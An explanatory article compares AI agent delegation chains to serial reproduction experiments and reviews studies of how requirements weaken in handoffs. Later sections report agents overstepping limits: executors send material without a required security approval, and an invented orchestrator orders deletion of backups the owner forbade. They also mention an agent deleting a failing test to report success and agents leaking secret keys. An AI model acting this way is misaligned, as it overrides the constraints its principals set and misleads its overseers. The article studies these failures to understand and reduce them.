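# Whether AI Delegation Chains Behave Like Serial Reproduction Experiments

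## What is being compared?

Serial reproduction is a procedure from experimental psychology in which each participant reproduces the previous participant's version of a message. The line of participants is called a transmission chain. Psychologists have used these chains for about a century to study how stories, drawings and rumours change as people pass them on. The party game "telephone" works in much the same way.

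Delegation among AI agents looks like serial reproduction from the outside. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can search the web, run commands and edit files. Agents now hand parts of their work to other agents. A delegation chain is a sequence in which a person or agent gives a task to an agent, which gives all or part of it to another. Many engineers and researchers expect the task to change along the chain, as a story does when it passes through ten people. Drift is a change that alters what the task requires or forbids and that the person who set the task did not intend. How well findings about stories can predict drift depends on how much the two procedures have in common.

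### Bartlett's procedure

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett developed serial reproduction at Cambridge in the 1910s, after Norbert Wiener suggested the idea to him. According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, a participant read a short text twice at ordinary speed and wrote it out from memory about 15 to 30 minutes later. The next participant did the same with that written version, without seeing the original or receiving anything else from the first participant. Bartlett then compared the versions in order and noted what people had left out, added or changed. He rarely counted anything, and printed whole chains so that readers could check his interpretation. He used folk tales, newspaper cuttings, arguments and drawings. According to *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a chapter of the book he first published in 1932, he wanted to study the combined effect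 of changes made by many different people.

Bartlett's best-known text was *The War of the Ghosts*, a Native American tale in which "something black" comes out of a man's mouth just before he dies at the end. In one chain of retellings, the black thing had become the man's soul by the fourth version and later became his spirit. In the ninth version, a companion tells the man he will not die, but he does, and neither the black thing nor the spirit appears.

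### How a task passes between agents

In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, its delegates (often called subagents). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the steps for a research tool. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) still recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses.

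When a person types a request, the orchestrator makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because its context, the text a model works from when it produces its next output, has a size limit, and anything beyond that limit may be lost. The orchestrator then writes an assignment for each delegate. Anthropic found that a good assignment contains an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early orchestrators wrote far less. After a single handoff with an instruction like "research the semiconductor shortage", one delegate looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

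Each delegate normally begins with a fresh context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the orchestrator passes down only a written prompt, unless the delegate is a "fork" that starts from the existing conversation. Anthropic therefore tells developers to include file paths, error messages and earlier decisions in the prompt. The delegate then works, often over many steps, reading each result before choosing the next action. Anthropic specifies that only the delegate's final message, not these intermediate steps, goes back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator combines the reports and either sends out more delegates or writes the answer.

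Text therefore passes between agents in both directions, with assignments carrying what the person wants down to delegates and reports carrying what the delegates found back up. Both are handoffs, meaning any text or file that one agent passes to the next so that work can continue. An orchestrator may read the last report before writing its next assignment, so one handoff can influence another.

### One task and a faulty handoff

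Take an invented case. The owner of a small software company, which rents its computers and storage from a cloud provider, gives an orchestrator this instruction:

> Cut the cloud bill by about 15% this quarter, never touch the backups, and ask before changing anything customers would notice.

The goal is a lower bill by the end of the quarter. The 15% target is approximate, so a saving of 14% would probably please the owner, and nobody should do anything drastic to get from 14 to 15. "Never touch the backups" is a prohibition that holds however much the backups cost. The last clause is a binding requirement, a condition that rules out certain actions until it is met. The owner must approve any change that customers would notice before it is made.

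The orchestrator looks through the bill, sees that storage takes up a good part of it, and writes to a delegate:

> Reduce storage costs by 15%. Remove old snapshots and unused disks, and avoid disrupting customers.

This assignment changes the owner's request in several ways, though it reads like a competent one. The delegate now has orders to delete snapshots, which are saved copies of a disk. In this company they are the backups, the one thing the owner put off limits. "Ask before" is now "avoid", which gives the delegate a decision the owner had reserved. The deadline and the word "about" are missing. The 15% cut now applies only to storage instead of the whole bill, so if storage makes up a third of the bill, the delegate can fully meet the target while saving the company only 5%.

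Other changes are fine. An orchestrator is supposed to narrow the job, in this case to storage, and the suggestion about unused disks is sensible even though the owner never made it. A word-by-word comparison with the original would flag these changes along with the damaging ones.

### The telephone analogy

Anthropic's engineers were already using the comparison in 2025. An appendix to the account of the research system advises developers to let delegates save their output as files and pass back only a reference, to minimize the "game of telephone". A later guide, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, applies the phrase to teams in which separate agents plan, write and test code, with "each handoff degrading fidelity". The guide offers little evidence for this. It mentions one experiment in which the agents in such a team spent more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and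 write) on coordination than on the work, but that doesn't show whether fidelity degrades. In April 2026 Anthropic added that when delegates' discoveries must pass through an orchestrator, critical details are often "lost or summarized away" after several handoffs.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that small errors can accumulate into larger ones as messages pass through a chain of agents. In their hypothetical example of a power cut, a single handoff is enough to cause a misunderstanding. An agent that manages the grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean repaired and tells residents to resume normal use. Bartlett's method of comparing written versions could miss this error until somebody paraphrased the message,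 because the word itself doesn't change.

The boldest version comes from a practitioner's blog. tianpan.co's *The Telephone Game in Your Agent Pipeline*, published in July 2026, tells developers: "Your pipeline is a transmission chain with extra steps." It describes a system that delivers a confident answer after five handoffs and violates a constraint the user had stated plainly at the start. If each handoff keeps 90% of the information that matters, the post calculates, five of them keep 59%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the same reasoning into a formula. If every handoff loses a share ε of what the person intended, the loss after k handoffs is

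1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε at 3%, that comes to 14.1% for a chain of five agents and 26.3% for a chain of ten. Both the 3% and the blog's 90% are assumed rates.

It is also unclear what the formula would mean for an actual instruction. A 14% loss could mean that a rule such as "never touch the backups" softens a little in every chain, or that it disappears from one chain in seven and survives whole in the other six. The difference would matter to the owner of the backups, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* switches between the two readings, starting with the probability that a handoff preserves the intent and ending with a share of intent lost. Under either reading, the calculation also needs the strong assumption that nothing lost at one handoff is restored at a later one.

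Direct experiments on agents are more recent. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, explicitly places agent handoffs in Bartlett's tradition. Eight agents took turns playing one round each of a small game with hidden rules, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next player. After eight rounds, the chain had got about as far as a single agent with its full history did in four, and all six models Liu tested learned less in the chain than alone. This shows that chains of agents can lose information, but the notes carried knowledge the agents had to work out by playing, rather than a prohibition or an approval condition they had been given to pass on. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a paper on relays of agents, notes a related gap in earlier studies of language-model chains, most of which used translation or social content instead of checkable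 facts about a task.

### Four differences from copying

**Delegates rewrite the task.** Bartlett asked people to reproduce a text, whereas an orchestrator has to split one task into several smaller ones, and each delegate may split its own part again. A storage delegate given the owner's exact words would still not know how much of the saving to look for in storage. When an orchestrator rewrites the task, it can specify that snapshots count as backups, but it can also fill a gap with its own guess. Because the wording is bound to change, any test for drift has to check whether the requirements were preserved.

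**Delegates may see the original.** In Bartlett's chains, only the first participant saw it. Delegates under an orchestrator generally can't see the full task either, according to Reid and colleagues, but that is a design choice. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), one model breaks off a programming job and another takes over, and both receive the same task description. The owner's instruction is 21 words long, so an orchestrator could paste it into every assignment. Seeing the original may not be enough, however. Wagoner mentions a 1955 study in which people saw the original story again after writing their own versions, but went on reproducing it the way they had the first time.

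**Delegates get feedback from the work.** A programming agent can run its code and watch a test fail, whereas a participant who wrote "soul" where the story had "a black thing" never found out about the mistake. In *The Handoff Tax*, the second model also inherits the files as the first one left them and sees the output of each command it runs. The information a delegate gets from doing the work is execution feedback. In the cloud bill example, the provider's billing page would soon show whether the saving was anywhere near 15%, but a deleted backup might go unnoticed until somebody needed it.

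**Teams branch and are shallow.** The chain that turned the black thing into a soul was a single line of nine versions. Anthropic's research orchestrator starts three to five delegates in parallel, and each reports directly back to it. The orchestrator rewrites the owner's instruction once before a delegate acts on it, so the k in the formula is closer to one than to ten. But if an orchestrator writes ten assignments and each has an independent 3% chance of omitting the rule about backups, the chance that at least one delegate isn't told the rule is again 26.3%. Independence is doubtful, though, because one orchestrator writes all ten assignments from the same plan and may well include the rule every time or forget it every time. Chains can also grow longer, because a delegate can become an orchestrator and a long job can pass through many rounds of reports and new assignments.

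## What happens to a message in a chain, and why?

One of Bartlett's chains began with an Egyptian hieroglyph that looks like an owl and ended with a drawing of a cat. Bartlett thought that people reshape their memories to fit their expectations, and that a chain exaggerates the effect. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, turned this idea into an equation. An experiment can disprove the equation because it specifies where a chain should settle and how quickly.

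### A glimpse and an expectation

Xu and Griffiths replaced Bartlett's folk tales with the width of a schematic fish, which is easier to measure. Each participant saw a fish on a screen for half a second, then adjusted a second fish until it seemed to have the same width. The next participant saw that adjusted fish.

Half a second isn't long, so the participant has only a rough idea of the width. The participant also has a prior, which is what they expected before this fish appeared. Someone who has seen hundreds of fish about 4 cm wide, and then glimpses one that looks like 6, has reason to suspect that the true width was a bit less than 6. Working out how much less takes four quantities:

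- xₙ is the width that participant n sees, and xₙ₊₁ is the width that the same participant produces for the next one to see.
- μ₀ is the width the participant expects on average, the middle of the prior.
- σ₀² is the variance of the prior, a measure of how much the participant expects fish to differ from one another.
- σₓ² is the variance of the noise, a measure of how far a glimpsed width tends to be from the true one.

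Xu and Griffiths assume that the prior and the noise both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They also assume that the participant combines them by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence. For each possible true width, the rule multiplies how probable that width was beforehand by how probable the glimpse would be if that width were the true one. Multiplying two bell curves gives a third, with its peak somewhere between xₙ and μ₀. Each side counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The share of the weight that goes to the glimpse is therefore

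λ = (1/σₓ²) / (1/σₓ² + 1/σ₀²) = 1 / (1 + σₓ²/σ₀²)

and the rest, 1 − λ, goes to the expectation. The participant remembers a width from the combined curve and reproduces it with a little more noise, so the next participant sees

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − λ)μ₀ + λxₙ + noise

where the noise averages zero. If participants get a good look at the fish, λ is close to 1 and each copy stays near the last one. If the view is poor, or if participants feel sure that all fish are much the same size, λ falls and the copies move quickly toward μ₀.

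In this account, each participant is right to lean toward the expected width, because doing so makes their guess more accurate on average, as long as the expectation is sound. The problem arises because the next participant treats the adjusted width as a fresh observation and adjusts it again.

Subtracting μ₀ from both sides makes the effect of repetition easier to see:

xₙ₊₁ − μ₀ = λ(xₙ − μ₀) + noise

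On average, each reproduction multiplies the distance from the expected width by λ, so after k reproductions a fraction λᵏ is left. In their simulations, Xu and Griffiths set σₓ to 0.5 and σ₀ to 1, which makes λ equal to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Suppose that participants with these values expect a fish of 3.66 cm and the first one sees a fish of 5.66 cm, exactly 2 cm too wide:

| Reproductions | Share of the original distance left | Average width |
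|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.66 cm |
| 1 | 80% | 5.26 cm |
| 5 | 33% | 4.32 cm |
| 10 | 11% | 3.87 cm |
| 20 | 1% | 3.68 cm |

These are averages over many chains. A single chain never settles on one width, because every participant adds noise. In the long run its widths have a variance of σₓ² + σ₀², so here they typically lie about 1.1 cm from 3.66 cm. The distribution of widths across chains does settle, and by then it no longer depends on the first fish.

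Xu and Griffiths also tried other assumptions about memory. A participant might store the single best guess instead of a random draw from the combined curve, or reproduce the stored width perfectly. These changes affect only the noise. Xu and Griffiths noted in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, a shorter account of the same work, that all the versions centre on μ₀.

The distance shrinks geometrically, as does the quantity subject to a constant loss per handoff in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, but the two quantities are different. A fish that starts at 3.66 cm has no distance to lose, so its length stays the same on average through any number of reproductions. If instructions behave similarly, ordinary ones should pass down a chain almost unchanged while unusual ones are distorted, and an average loss rate would describe neither.

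### Testing the equation on people

In the first experiment, Xu and Griffiths taught one group of students that the fish on an imaginary farm average 3.66 cm wide, and another group that they average 4.72 cm. Each group then formed chains of 18 people. The first person in each chain saw the same spread of 120 widths, and everyone after that saw the previous person's reproductions.

The first participants in the two groups produced nearly identical averages, 4.22 and 4.21 cm. By the eighteenth participant, the averages were 3.20 cm in the group trained on narrower fish and 3.68 cm in the other. The chains had moved apart in the direction of the training, which is the equation's main prediction. But both averages had fallen well below the widths the students had learned.

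Xu and Griffiths suspected that students arrived with their own ideas of how wide fish are. To test this, they ran the task without training and gave each person's reproductions back to that person, making a chain with one member. These chains settled at a width of 3.54 cm. The fish got wider in nearly all the chains that started with the narrowest ones, so people weren't simply shrinking everything. Xu and Griffiths concluded that the trained students had used a compromise between the farm fish and the fish they already had in mind.

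That works for the group trained on 4.72 cm, which ended between 3.54 and 4.72. It doesn't quite work for the other group, whose chain ended at 3.20 when a compromise should lie between 3.54 and 3.66. When Xu and Griffiths repeated the trained version with one-person chains, that group again came out too low, at 3.32. Something else was making the fish narrower, and we can't tell what from the equation. The one-person results also favor the theory slightly more than they appear to, because Xu and Griffiths left out participants whose chains failed to come together.

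A final experiment taught people to expect two widths of fish, with red fish averaging 3.66 cm and blue fish 4.72 cm. When participants could see the colour, the chains of 34 out of 35 people settled around two separate widths. When all the fish were grey, this happened for only about half of the participants. So a chain can settle around more than one value, and a cue passed along with the message, such as a colour, can determine which.

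### From fish to languages

The equation for the fish is a special case of a general result. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studied chains in which each learner hears some sentences, infers which language they came from, and speaks that language to the next learner. The "languages" can be any set of competing hypotheses. Each learner starts with a prior probability for every language and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after hearing the sentences.

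Suppose that learners choose languages by sampling, so a learner who gives a language a 70% chance after hearing the evidence adopts it 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner adopts a given language then converges on that language's prior probability. The first language and the number of sentences each learner hears affect how long this takes, but not the final probabilities.

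The core of the proof starts with the case where the languages spoken at some point in the chain already match the prior. The sentences that learners hear are then exactly the mixture the prior would lead them to expect. Averaged over that mixture, their updated beliefs equal the prior, so the next generation's languages match it too. The chain therefore stays at the prior once it gets there, and under mild conditions the prior is the only distribution for which this is true. Griffiths and Kalish also give a more intuitive reason, which is that the original sentences enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner.

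The outcome changes when learners maximise, meaning they always adopt the language that seems most likely. Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages, and putting numbers into their formulas shows how large the difference can be. Suppose learners give the first language a prior probability of 60%, the two languages agree on half of what people talk about, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and each learner hears one utterance.

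With sampling, 60% of learners far down the chain speak the first language. With maximising, about 95% do. When an utterance fits both languages, it gives no evidence about which one the speaker used, so a maximising learner always chooses the first language, which has the higher prior. As a result, learners taught by a speaker of the second language end up with the first more than half the time. Learners taught by a speaker of the first language end up with the second only 2.5% of the time, when someone makes an error on a point where the two differ. The strength of the preference hardly matters. A prior of 55% or 90% would lead to the same 95%, which depends only on how much the languages overlap and how often people make errors.

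Maximising is the more worrying case for a chain of agents. If every agent acts on the most likely reading of an unclear instruction, a mild preference for one reading can almost eliminate the other over the chain. Each agent is still behaving sensibly, because choosing the most likely reading gives it the best chance of being right on any single occasion.

### What the results assume

Four assumptions do most of the work in these results.

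- **Each participant sees only the last version.** Xu and Griffiths checked this in their chains of 18. Once they knew the last width, the one before it told them almost nothing about the next (the correlations were 0.04 and 0.01). A participant who could also see the original would need another term in the equation.
- **Participants are trying to reproduce what they saw.** If the task were to make each fish a little more attractive, the chain would move for reasons that have nothing to do with memory.
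- **Everyone has the same prior.** When priors differ, the result leans toward whoever came last. With λ at 0.8, the last participant's expectation gets 20% of the weight and the one before gets 16%. The last five together get 67%, more than the original and everybody earlier combined.
- **Nothing arrives from outside.** Nobody in the chain ever measures a real fish. A single accurate measurement would undo many steps of drift.

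The results also require some uncertainty in the chain. If σₓ is zero, λ equals 1 and the width passes down unchanged. Griffiths and Kalish found the same for languages. If two languages never agree on anything and speakers never make mistakes, a chain that starts with one of them always keeps it.

Language models look least like Bartlett's participants on this last condition. A model that reads a handoff has the exact words in its context while it writes the next one, so there is no half-hour delay in which it could forget them. It can still be uncertain about what the words mean and which of them matter to the next reader. It isn't obvious that this uncertainty behaves like a blurry view of a fish, and only experiments with models can show whether it does.

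### A news story after 100 models

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, February 2026) ran the telephone game on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news story about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million on its libraries, and marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. A fresh copy of the model received the story and wrote a message for the next copy, which saw only that message and the same instruction. The experiment had 100 chains of 100 steps each.

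On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived to the end, and the text shrank to about 50 words. About two-thirds of the details disappeared within the first 20 steps, and after that the number stayed at around nine. A constant rate of loss can't produce this curve, because losing two-thirds of the details every 20 steps would leave about a tenth of one detail after 100.

The details went in a fairly clear order. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured how many steps it took for half of the chains to lose each kind:

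| Kind of detail | Steps until half were gone |
|---|---|
| Hedges and attributed claims | 1 |
| Quotations, percentages and durations | 1 to 3 |
| People's names, dates and the vote count | 7 to 57 |
| The city's name, the cost and other quantities | over 100 |

By the end of the chain, readers could still learn that Riverside was spending $4.7 million on libraries, but seldom that a councilman expected the budget to grow. Tentative claims disappeared just as fast as their hedges, so the numbers don't really support Ghafouri and Ferrara's suggestion that such claims lose their hedges and get passed on as facts.

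It is also hard to tell whether the kind of detail mattered. The story's only place name opens the first sentence, while its only two hedges are in politicians' remarks further down. A summary would keep the place name and drop the hedges even if its writer were not biased against hedges. Separating the two explanations would require a story with a hedge on its main point.

A second experiment comes closer to that. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a paragraph on artificial sweeteners and weight, from one in which everything is "speculative" to one in which it is a "mathematical fact". Another model rated how certain each version sounded on a scale from 0 to 10. The originals ran from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, the most cautious versions sounded more certain and the most confident less so, with all ten averaging around 4.4 and only 0.6 between the highest and lowest.

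This looks a lot like the fish. Texts that start in very different places end up in nearly the same one, which researchers call an attractor. The cautious paragraphs ended up moderately certain, and the overconfident ones picked up qualifications that nobody had given them, so the first experiment can't be explained by models simply stripping out hedges. A chain seems to bring text to the level of certainty that the model normally writes with, adding or removing hedges depending on where the text started.

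The fit isn't perfect. After 100 steps, the versions that began assertive still scored slightly higher than those that began hedged (4.54 against 4.29). With λ at 0.8, the difference would have disappeared long before then.

The plateau in the library story also has a simpler explanation than a prior. If some details are fragile and others sturdy, each with its own fixed chance of being dropped, the fragile ones go first, the sturdy ones stay, and the total levels off without anything pulling the text toward an expected form. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as compression because the chains in this experiment deleted details without replacing them with generic content. Bartlett's owl, by contrast, changed into a different animal.

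In other experiments, the models did add new material. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent a neutral discussion of data privacy, describing the different views of three groups of people, down the chain. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived. The share of instructional phrases such as "ensure" and "prioritize" nearly tripled, and numbered lists appeared where the original had none. The description of people's views had partly become advice. This is awkward for agents, since the next reader may well act on the advice.

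How well a point survives also depends on what else is in the message. In a text about housing policy, an argument about emissions kept 34% of its key terms when it was the only argument, but 14% when it appeared with three others, two of them stronger. Its wording was the same in both cases. A secondary condition in a long assignment might be at risk for the same reason, however clearly it is written.

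A text that has lost details in a chain does not always look worse to readers. About 200 people read either the original sweetener paragraphs or versions that had been through the chain, and they rated the processed versions as more credible. Readers of the library story noticed that the later version told them less, but they had no way to know what was missing. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to rewrite the last message of each chain for a human reader, it restored almost none of the lost details because it had no source for them.

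### How much depends on the instruction

All of these chains used one model and one instruction, which told each copy to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". A copy that left out the councilman's quotation was following that instruction, and a few rounds of keeping only the important parts would naturally reduce a 195-word story to a short summary. The experiment therefore measures the omissions the instruction asked for together with the details a model loses just by passing on a message.

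In Ghafouri and Ferrara's own data, one step with a new instruction changed a post's emotional tone far more than the previous 100 steps had. They sent an anxious post about a new job down the chain, and after 100 steps 96% of the texts still read as mainly anxious. They then added a step in which the model had to share the text with a human reader instead of an AI agent. After that step, only 27% still read as anxious, and most of the rest had become hopeful.

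An earlier study varied the instruction on purpose. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, used six models that are now well out of date, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, and chains of 50 steps. Some chains had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, some had to take inspiration from it, and some had to continue it. Perez and colleagues scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the score at the end of a chain from the score at the start:

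final score = I + s × initial score

If the slope s is close to 1, the text ends up roughly where it began. If s is close to 0, the starting text hardly matters and the attractor is strong. Perez and colleagues define the attractor's strength as 1 − s and its position as I/(1 − s), the score at which the final and initial values are equal. This is the fish equation applied to a whole chain at once, so s is equivalent to λ⁵⁰. A slope of 0.1, for instance, would mean a λ of about 0.955 at each step. Unlike Xu and Griffiths, Perez and colleagues don't assume that the pull comes from a prior. They think it may be a mistake to say that language models have priors in the human sense, and their method requires only the scores.

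Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. Continuing a text produced the strongest, followed by taking inspiration from it, then rephrasing it. Even after 50 steps of rephrasing, positive texts mostly stayed positive and negative texts mostly stayed negative. Toxicity, however, fell almost to zero very quickly.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every combination of model, task and property, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their definition counts any slope between −1 and 1 as an attractor, and random error in the scores is enough to pull a slope below 1. The ranking of the three instructions is better evidence, and a follow-up that changed only how much freedom the instruction allowed gave the same result.

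The attractors also differed between models. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. Further training to follow instructions moved some attractors too. The specific attractors from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current models, and a team that mixes models may not have the shared prior that the mathematics requires.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that use language models to simulate human groups, provides the most direct test of asking for accuracy. It reran five experiments, including a 2025 telephone game by Liu and colleagues, which is separate from Liu's game with hidden rules. Fifteen agents passed on a message, and the original instructions told them to do so "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the messages moved away from the starting message significantly faster.

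They also told a third set of agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The difference between these chains and the ones with no instruction about accuracy was about four times as large as the difference between the accurate and the uninstructed chains (0.044 against 0.011), but it was too noisy to reach statistical significance. The estimates therefore don't support the conclusion that uninstructed agents distort a message as badly as agents who are trying to.

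The auditors saw the demand for accuracy as a flaw because they wanted to know whether agents distort rumours the way people do, and testing agents told to be accurate can't show that. The same finding is good news for delegation, because whoever builds a team of agents writes the instructions and can ask for accuracy.

It is less clear how much that would help with a task, because the auditors measured accuracy by semantic similarity, a score for how close two texts are in overall meaning. "Ask before changing anything customers would notice" and "avoid changing anything customers would notice" would probably score as very close, but only the first requires asking, which is what matters to the owner of the software company.

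The audit raises another doubt about all such experiments. When six recent models read the instructions from the 576 studies, they correctly identified the social experiment behind them 65.2% of the time. A model that recognises the telephone game may write to match its expected outcome. An orchestrator assigning work on a cloud bill has no experiment to recognise, so results from the game may not apply to it.

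### What the chains predict for a delegated task

Four findings from the chains suggest what might happen to the software owner's request for a lower cloud bill on its way to a delegate.

Convergence on the prior suggests that the request will come to resemble a typical request to cut cloud costs. It should pick up details the model associates with such jobs, such as deleting old snapshots, and lose those peculiar to this owner, so requests from very different owners should end up similar. The sweetener paragraphs suggest that strong wording would also soften, so "never touch" might become "be careful with".

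Because chains tend to lose qualifiers, "about", "this quarter" and "ask before" are more likely to disappear than "15%" or "storage". This effect is the least certain of the four to carry over to delegation, because none of the chains in these experiments contained a rule that the next agent had to obey, and a model may treat a prohibition much more carefully than a politician's hedge in a news story.

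If the early loss and later plateau also occur in delegation, short chains offer little protection. The library story lost half of its hedges in one step, and the owner's request takes one step to reach the first delegate. By the same reasoning, a tenth layer of agents should do much less harm than the first.

The dependence on the instruction is the most hopeful of the four. An orchestrator told to pass on every condition in the owner's own words should lose far fewer conditions than one told to pass on the important parts. If it doesn't, something other than how people ask for the handoff must be causing the drift.

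## Do requirements keep their force when a task is handed on?

Researchers often score a transmission chain by how closely a late version resembles the first. That makes sense for a news story, which participants are supposed to keep the same. It makes less sense for an assignment, which an orchestrator is supposed to change. Suppose the orchestrator working on the cloud bill writes this:

> List every disk that no machine has read from since June, with its monthly cost. Do not delete or modify any of them.

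Or suppose it writes this:

> Cut the cloud bill by about 15% this quarter, never touch the backups, and ask before changing anything customers would notice. The owner is busy, so collect the approvals afterwards and don't let them hold up the savings.

The request for a list of disks shares no words with the owner's instruction, yet a delegate that follows it can't break any of the owner's conditions. The longer assignment repeats all 21 of the owner's words in order and then cancels the approval condition. A measure that counts shared words would score the longer assignment much higher. A semantic similarity score would probably also be higher for it, because one contrary sentence changes the overall meaning of a paragraph only slightly.

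A delegate with the longer assignment could correctly report that the owner wants to approve certain changes, and then make those changes without asking. A test for drift therefore has to distinguish between a delegate mentioning a requirement and treating it as binding.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *Facts Without Rules* that AI summaries can preserve facts much better than rules. They wrote 36 short office scenarios that mixed facts the next agent needed, such as a time, with rules about using the information, such as "for the scheduler only". One model summarised each scenario for the next agent, and another scored how well each fact and rule had survived, from 0 for absent to 1 for preserved. When the summary was limited to one sentence of 25 words, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.997 on facts and 0.69 on rules, and DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 0.97 and 0.58. The scenarios averaged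 only 29 words, so the limit didn't require drastic cuts.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues also report that fact scores and rule scores were almost uncorrelated in summaries without the strict limit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly every summary kept nearly all of its facts, and a score that hardly varies can't correlate with much. The gap between the scores is better evidence. A check of the facts alone would have rated the 25-word summaries almost perfect, although they had lost between a quarter and two-fifths of the rules.

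### An argument about where requirements weaken

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave this problem the name "constraint drift" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, a position paper from May. They say a constraint has force when four things are true. The agent has it available at the moment of acting, it is tied to the permission the agent is using, the system can check it against the effects of the action, and the records later show why the system allowed the action. They argue that constraints can lose this force in five places, and give an example of each from programming:

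- In memory, a summary turns a ban on deleting anything outside the login code into "clean up irrelevant files".
- In delegation, permission to inspect a system becomes permission to edit its live configuration.
- In communication, an agent puts a secret key into a message to another agent.
- In record-keeping, the log shows that an agent deleted a file but gives no evidence that anyone authorised it.
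- In optimisation, an agent deletes a failing test so that it can report success.

The examples are illustrations, and the paper's data cover only part of the list. Li, Ma and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, an existing set of tests for privacy leaks. Sensitive information appeared in the final output of 27.2% of runs and in messages between agents in 68.8%. Filtering the final output reduced its figure to 2.9% but left the internal messages unchanged. A clean final answer can therefore hide a violation earlier in the run. Li, Ma and colleagues explicitly excluded delegation from the evaluation, so the results don't show that requirements weaken when one agent assigns work to another.

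### A reviewer, a handoff and an executor

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that claim three months later in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In one of their tasks, a company wants to send out a vendor summary before a deadline. Sharing it outside the company requires a security review, and nobody has approved it yet. Each run of a task, or episode, has three stages:

1. A reviewer, a model that can see the full policy, identifies the missing approval.
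2. A second model call writes a handoff from the task and the review.
3. An executor, the delegate in this set-up, reads the handoff and picks an action from a fixed list. It can't see the full policy.

In the paper's opening example, the handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete later. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

Sun and colleagues break a binding requirement into four parts: the stop status (whether the action is currently blocked), the prerequisite (what has to happen first), the owner (who can make it happen), and the fallback (what the delegate may do in the meantime). For the cloud bill, a change that customers would notice is blocked until the head of the company approves it, and a sensible fallback would be to prepare the change and wait. The word "approval" alone gives a delegate only the prerequisite,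 so the delegate may not learn that it has to stop.

In each handoff, Sun and colleagues then counted a requirement as deactivated if the text no longer required the prerequisite to be met before the action, whether the writer had turned the requirement into a caveat, put it off, left it out or dropped a part the executor needed. They separately recorded whether the executor chose a forbidden action.

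The main experiment had 1,296 episodes and used six model configurations. The reviewer found the missing prerequisite in every episode, and the permissions never changed afterwards, so the weakening must have happened in the handoff. In 336 control episodes, the handoff passed on the requirement directly. None of these handoffs lost it and no executor took a forbidden action. The other handoffs came from conditions that Sun and colleagues designed to put pressure on the requirement. These are some of them:

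| Condition | What happened to the requirement | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Passed on as it stood | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | Left for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression | Summarised over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | Discussed by agents who kept calling the risk low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
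| Plan assimilation | Fitted into a plan that already existed | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | Set beside a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Schema-preserving compression | Summarised within a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |

Multihop compression deactivated the most requirements, but ownership deferral led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. The two measures can rank the conditions differently because deactivation is judged from the handoff text, while forbidden actions depend on what the reader does with that text. If forbidden actions occurred only after handoffs that deactivated a requirement, then 79% of those handoffs led to a forbidden action under ownership deferral, compared with 33% under multihop compression.

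A likely reason is that compression mostly removes information, while deferral can add a reason to go ahead. In one of the paper's examples of deferral, an old memory note ends up looking like authorisation, and the executor receives the duty to check as something optional. A delegate with a vague note may still hesitate, but it has no reason to if it takes the approval as already dealt with. Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the ranking isn't very stable. In a separate experiment on compression, the two harshest procedures led to forbidden actions in 83.3% and 79.2% of episodes, well above the figure for ownership deferral.

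### Putting the requirement back

Sun and colleagues then gave each of 64 damaged handoffs to two executor set-ups, for 128 runs. With the handoffs left damaged, the executor recognised the requirement as blocking the action in 6.2% of runs and took a forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers restored all four parts, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

In a companion experiment with freshly written handoffs, the researchers restored one part at a time. With the prerequisite added, every handoff stated what was missing, but forbidden actions fell only from 81.2% to 73.4%. Adding only the stop label reduced them to zero. So an executor could still act after reading that an approval was missing, but it stopped when the handoff marked the action as blocked.

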